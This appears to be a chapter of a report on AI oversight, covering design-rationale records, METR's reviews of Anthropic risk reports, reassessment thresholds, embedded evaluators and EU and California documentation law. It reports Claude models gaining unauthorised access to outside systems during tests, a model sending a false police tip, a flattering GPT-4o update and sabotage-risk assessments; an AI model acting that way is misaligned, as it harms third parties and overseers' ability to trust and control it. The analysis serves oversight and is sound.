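The tools described so far can help people predict a model's behaviour and, less reliably, explain it. The reasons behind a design are harder to recover, because even a feature that is well explained may have no obvious origin. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature that pushes answers towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions. When they suppressed it, the model gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. This explains part of the mechanism, but they make no claim about whether somebody deliberately trained the model to do this or whether it came from the data by accident.

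Interpretability tools can sometimes recover part of a model's training history. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activity that reveal the subject. An engineer who inherited an undocumented model might use these traces to discover that a predecessor had trained it on medical questions. The engineer still wouldn't know whether the predecessor wanted a better medical assistant or was running an experiment that nobody meant to release.

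Other choices leave even less evidence for tests to find. An engineer could repeat Meta's small trial runs to see which of the texts left out of OPT-175B's training data cause instability. But no experiment on the model would reveal why Meta called other excluded texts "unsuitable", since Meta might have objected to copyright problems, privacy risks or poor writing.

A laboratory may not need to know the original reason for a choice if it can measure what the choice does now. A team that inherited the unexplained 200-word filter could train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and keep whichever option works better. This may be more useful than finding the original reason, which could be outdated or could have been wrong from the start. Marin, for example, recorded its reason for leaving out QK-Norm, but the reason was mistaken.

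This works well when the tests a team would run anyway reveal the purpose of a choice, but badly when the choice guards against something unusual. Suppose the owner of the thermostat in the earlier example had deleted the ninety-second pause while the sensor was still next to the hot pipe, then watched the heating for a week in July. The boiler would hardly have run, so nothing would have gone wrong. The engineer who asked for the pause would have known to test the change on a cold morning.

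A laboratory that wants to remove an old penalty from its reward signal might compare models trained with and without it on thousands of prompts and find no difference, because none of the prompts involves the situation the penalty was for. An AI agent that writes its own prompts might come across that situation, but the team would have known where to look if whoever added the penalty had left a one-line note.

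## What overseers need to know, and when a model must be assessed again

Overseers who judge a model's safety from outside the team usually can't ask colleagues about an old penalty, as an engineer can. They depend on developers who can answer questions and on records that explain why the developers made their choices. They also need past assessments to still apply to the model now in use, and each update makes that less likely.

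### What reviewers work from

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In the first review, METR examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that could lead to catastrophe, drawing on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For a later review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic wrote these reports specifically to explain its reasoning, but the reviewers still needed to question the people behind them.

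That second report, from February 2026, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The developers Krüger and Hebig interviewed were also poor judges of how well they knew their own systems, so a reviewer can't rely solely on an insider's account of what a model does.

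METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. Relying on later evidence is reasonable, but that evidence isn't available on the day a model is released.

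### When a lighter assessment is enough

Full assessments take a lot of work, and laboratories update their models every few months. Their policies therefore let them do less when a new version is only slightly more capable than one they have already assessed. This applies the step-by-step argument that an old assessment is good enough for a new model if the change between them is small.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment of a model if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that standard if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar work had accumulated.

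Anthropic applied this rule in August 2025 to Claude Opus 4.1, an update to Opus 4 that raised its score on a well-known programming test from 72.5 to 74.5 percent. The company decided that the update met neither condition, so the policy didn't require a comprehensive assessment. It ran automated tests voluntarily.

A laboratory can also write its assessment to cover models that don't exist yet. Anthropic argued that its 2025 sabotage assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope, and its February 2026 report covered "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". A less capable model may need less scrutiny, but it could still have a habit that the stronger one lacks. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models, for example, was unrelated to capability.

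Whether a model must be assessed again depends on which earlier model the laboratory compares it with. Suppose a full assessment is due whenever a model gains 25 percent on some measure, and five successive releases each gain 15 percent. If the laboratory compares each release with the one before it, none of the five is reassessed. If it compares them with the last model that was fully assessed before the series, a new assessment is due at the second release.

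| Release | Score | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the last fully assessed model | Full assessment due under the second comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | – | – | Already done |
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% | No |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32% | Yes |
| 3 | 152 | 15% | 15% | No |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 32% | Yes |
| 5 | 201 | 15% | 15% | No |

If the laboratory compares each release only with the previous one, it never has to do a full assessment, even though each release scores 15% higher than the last and the fifth scores about twice as high as the starting model (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01). If it compares each release with the last fully assessed model, it must do a full assessment at the second release and again at the fourth.

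Anthropic's 2025 rule used the safer comparison, but a laboratory could follow the same wording and still lose the protection if it counted light testing as a full assessment. If it runs a quick set of automated tests on release 1 and then treats release 1 as the new baseline, release 2 is again only 15 percent ahead, and the laboratory is in effect comparing each release only with the one before it.

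The choice of measure matters as well. On a test scored out of 100, a model that already scores above 80 can't gain 25 percent, so it can never trigger the rule. An average can also barely change while the individual scores rise and fall. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described an internal model as better than Claude Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and slightly better overall. An overseer would want to know which areas were better and which were worse. A time limit, like Anthropic's six months of accumulated work, helps because it requires another assessment even if the measure has missed the change.

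None of these comparisons would have caught the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because its test results looked fine. To catch changes like that, a laboratory has to reassess a model when its training changes, regardless of its scores. Someone then has to decide which of the many training changes justify reassessment.

Reassessment also matters less if a bad result has no consequences. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* a criticism that the new version drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

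### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the models the company had on 15 July. In one section, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

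If the models were safe because they couldn't do much damage, that reason stops holding sooner than the others would, since every gain in capability reduces the safety margin. A slightly more capable successor might well be safe too if the reason was well-understood training and the successor was trained the same way. But when the verdict depends on limited capability, a rule that exempts small gains from a full assessment exempts the changes that weaken the basis for that verdict.

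Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An overseer who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view.

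The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their text or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented on a draft.

METR more closely examined the section on automated research, for which it had extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold can prompt a closer look only if people can tell when a model has passed it, and METR's experts couldn't be sure even with unusually good access.

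METR published that verdict on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date the report describes. Careful outside review takes time, so as releases get faster, more reviews will cover models that a laboratory has already replaced. METR partly avoided the problem by publishing a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October.

### How long it takes to find out what a model did

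Even a recent assessment can leave out things the model has already done. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material to share with METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and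 found no other case as serious.

About seven months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of the January incident. In that time, Anthropic published a risk report covering Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed part of it. Nobody could take the incident into account, though it might not have changed METR's conclusion about automated research. In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions, including a false tip that a Claude model had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip took about two months to detect and report.

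More encouragingly, preparing for an overseer taught Anthropic something about its own model. The company could find the January incident because it had kept the transcripts, and it looked in the right place because outsiders were about to read them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators traditionally got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a laboratory may use a model internally long before releasing it, and too narrow, because some risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, points out that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

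People who watch development from inside could also see the separate changes that outsiders see only as one large jump. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could help assess its training pipelines as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

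OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

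Two of the partners have described their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The differences from METR's position at Anthropic are fairly clear from these descriptions.

| Evaluator | Access | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like an employee's, using company equipment and workspace | Risks from Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
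| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI sets the scope of access; Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access, and can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

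Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It negotiated some protections, including the right to report which requests OpenAI refused and direct contact with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. It also accepts no payment from OpenAI. But the ban on publishing results about internal models covers the period when, Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise.

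Even when an outside assessor has good access, the public may not learn much. After studying research at Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

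That last detail suggests that no contract can give evaluators knowledge the company itself lacks. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. But if nobody at the company knows why a reward signal has a particular penalty, evaluators who reach that level of understanding won't know either. They might still notice that nobody knows, which would be worth reporting.

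Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that the Anthropic arrangement amounts to oversight. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants, and that METR isn't independent enough, since it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's two critical reviews of the August report. Those reviews are some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, but the objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic can carry on even if METR tells people that a report is inadequate.

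Evaluators also turn over. Someone who spends six weeks learning how OpenAI tests its models takes that knowledge with them when they leave. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and it would help if some of the same evaluators took part.

### Whether staff can speak freely

If nobody wrote down a reason, an evaluator has to ask the person who remembers it. That person may answer more or less freely depending on what has happened to colleagues who talked.

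On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

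Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company needs rules about secrets, and someone doing safety work can break them. But remaining staff may not know the details either, and a cautious employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably share less than they permit. Such an employee might answer an evaluator's direct question but not mention a related problem that the evaluator didn't know to ask about. OpenAI's arrangements for its new assessors, announced five weeks later, include a protocol for discussions with employees. Its usefulness will depend largely on whether employees trust it.

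### What the law requires developers to record

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to write down the reasons for their decisions. A company that offers a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and update it. The contents listed in Annex XI include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The developer must also record what it designed the model to optimise for, and how it obtained, selected and cleaned the training data.

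This is close to a legal definition of design rationale, though it doesn't mention rejected options. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until August 2027. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, as defined in the Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can demand the documents and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know how much detail the Commission will require.

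Developers have to give the documentation to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it. A voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation, with a section on how and why the developer made the key decisions in training. The recommended length for that section is 200 words, and Marin's reasons for adding QK-Norm to one model would take up most of it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report, including a summary of those assessments, when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no percentage for a substantial modification, so a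 developer that compares each version only with the last could run into the accumulation problem here too.

The California law requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its safety framework, which includes its rules for testing models. It doesn't require developers to explain their design choices, so a company can change the reward signal used to train a model without recording a reason.

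California also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a grave danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. The law does little to protect employees who tell an evaluator, in ordinary conversation, why a pipeline is set up the way it is.

Suppose an engineer joins a laboratory two years after somebody chose the 200-word minimum for its web pages, and wants to know whether to lower it. California's documents wouldn't mention the filter. The European file should describe how the laboratory cleaned its data, and might explain that it removed short pages to improve quality, which the engineer could probably have guessed. The file is unlikely to say why the minimum was 200 rather than 100, because Annex XI covers only "key" choices and the developer decides which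 ones are key. Some choices that later cause trouble don't look important to anyone at the time, as with OpenAI's reward for its Nerdy personality.

A legal duty could still help indirectly, because a regulator who asks follow-up questions could give laboratories a reason to explain their choices, much as Linux maintainers give contributors a reason to explain theirs.

A record that lets a newcomer make the decision again needn't be long. For the thermostat in the earlier example, it could read: "The sensor is beside a hot pipe, so delete this pause if anyone moves the sensor." A compliance file might instead record that the program ignores unreliable readings after the boiler starts, which would be accurate, but the newcomer still wouldn't know whether to delete the pause.
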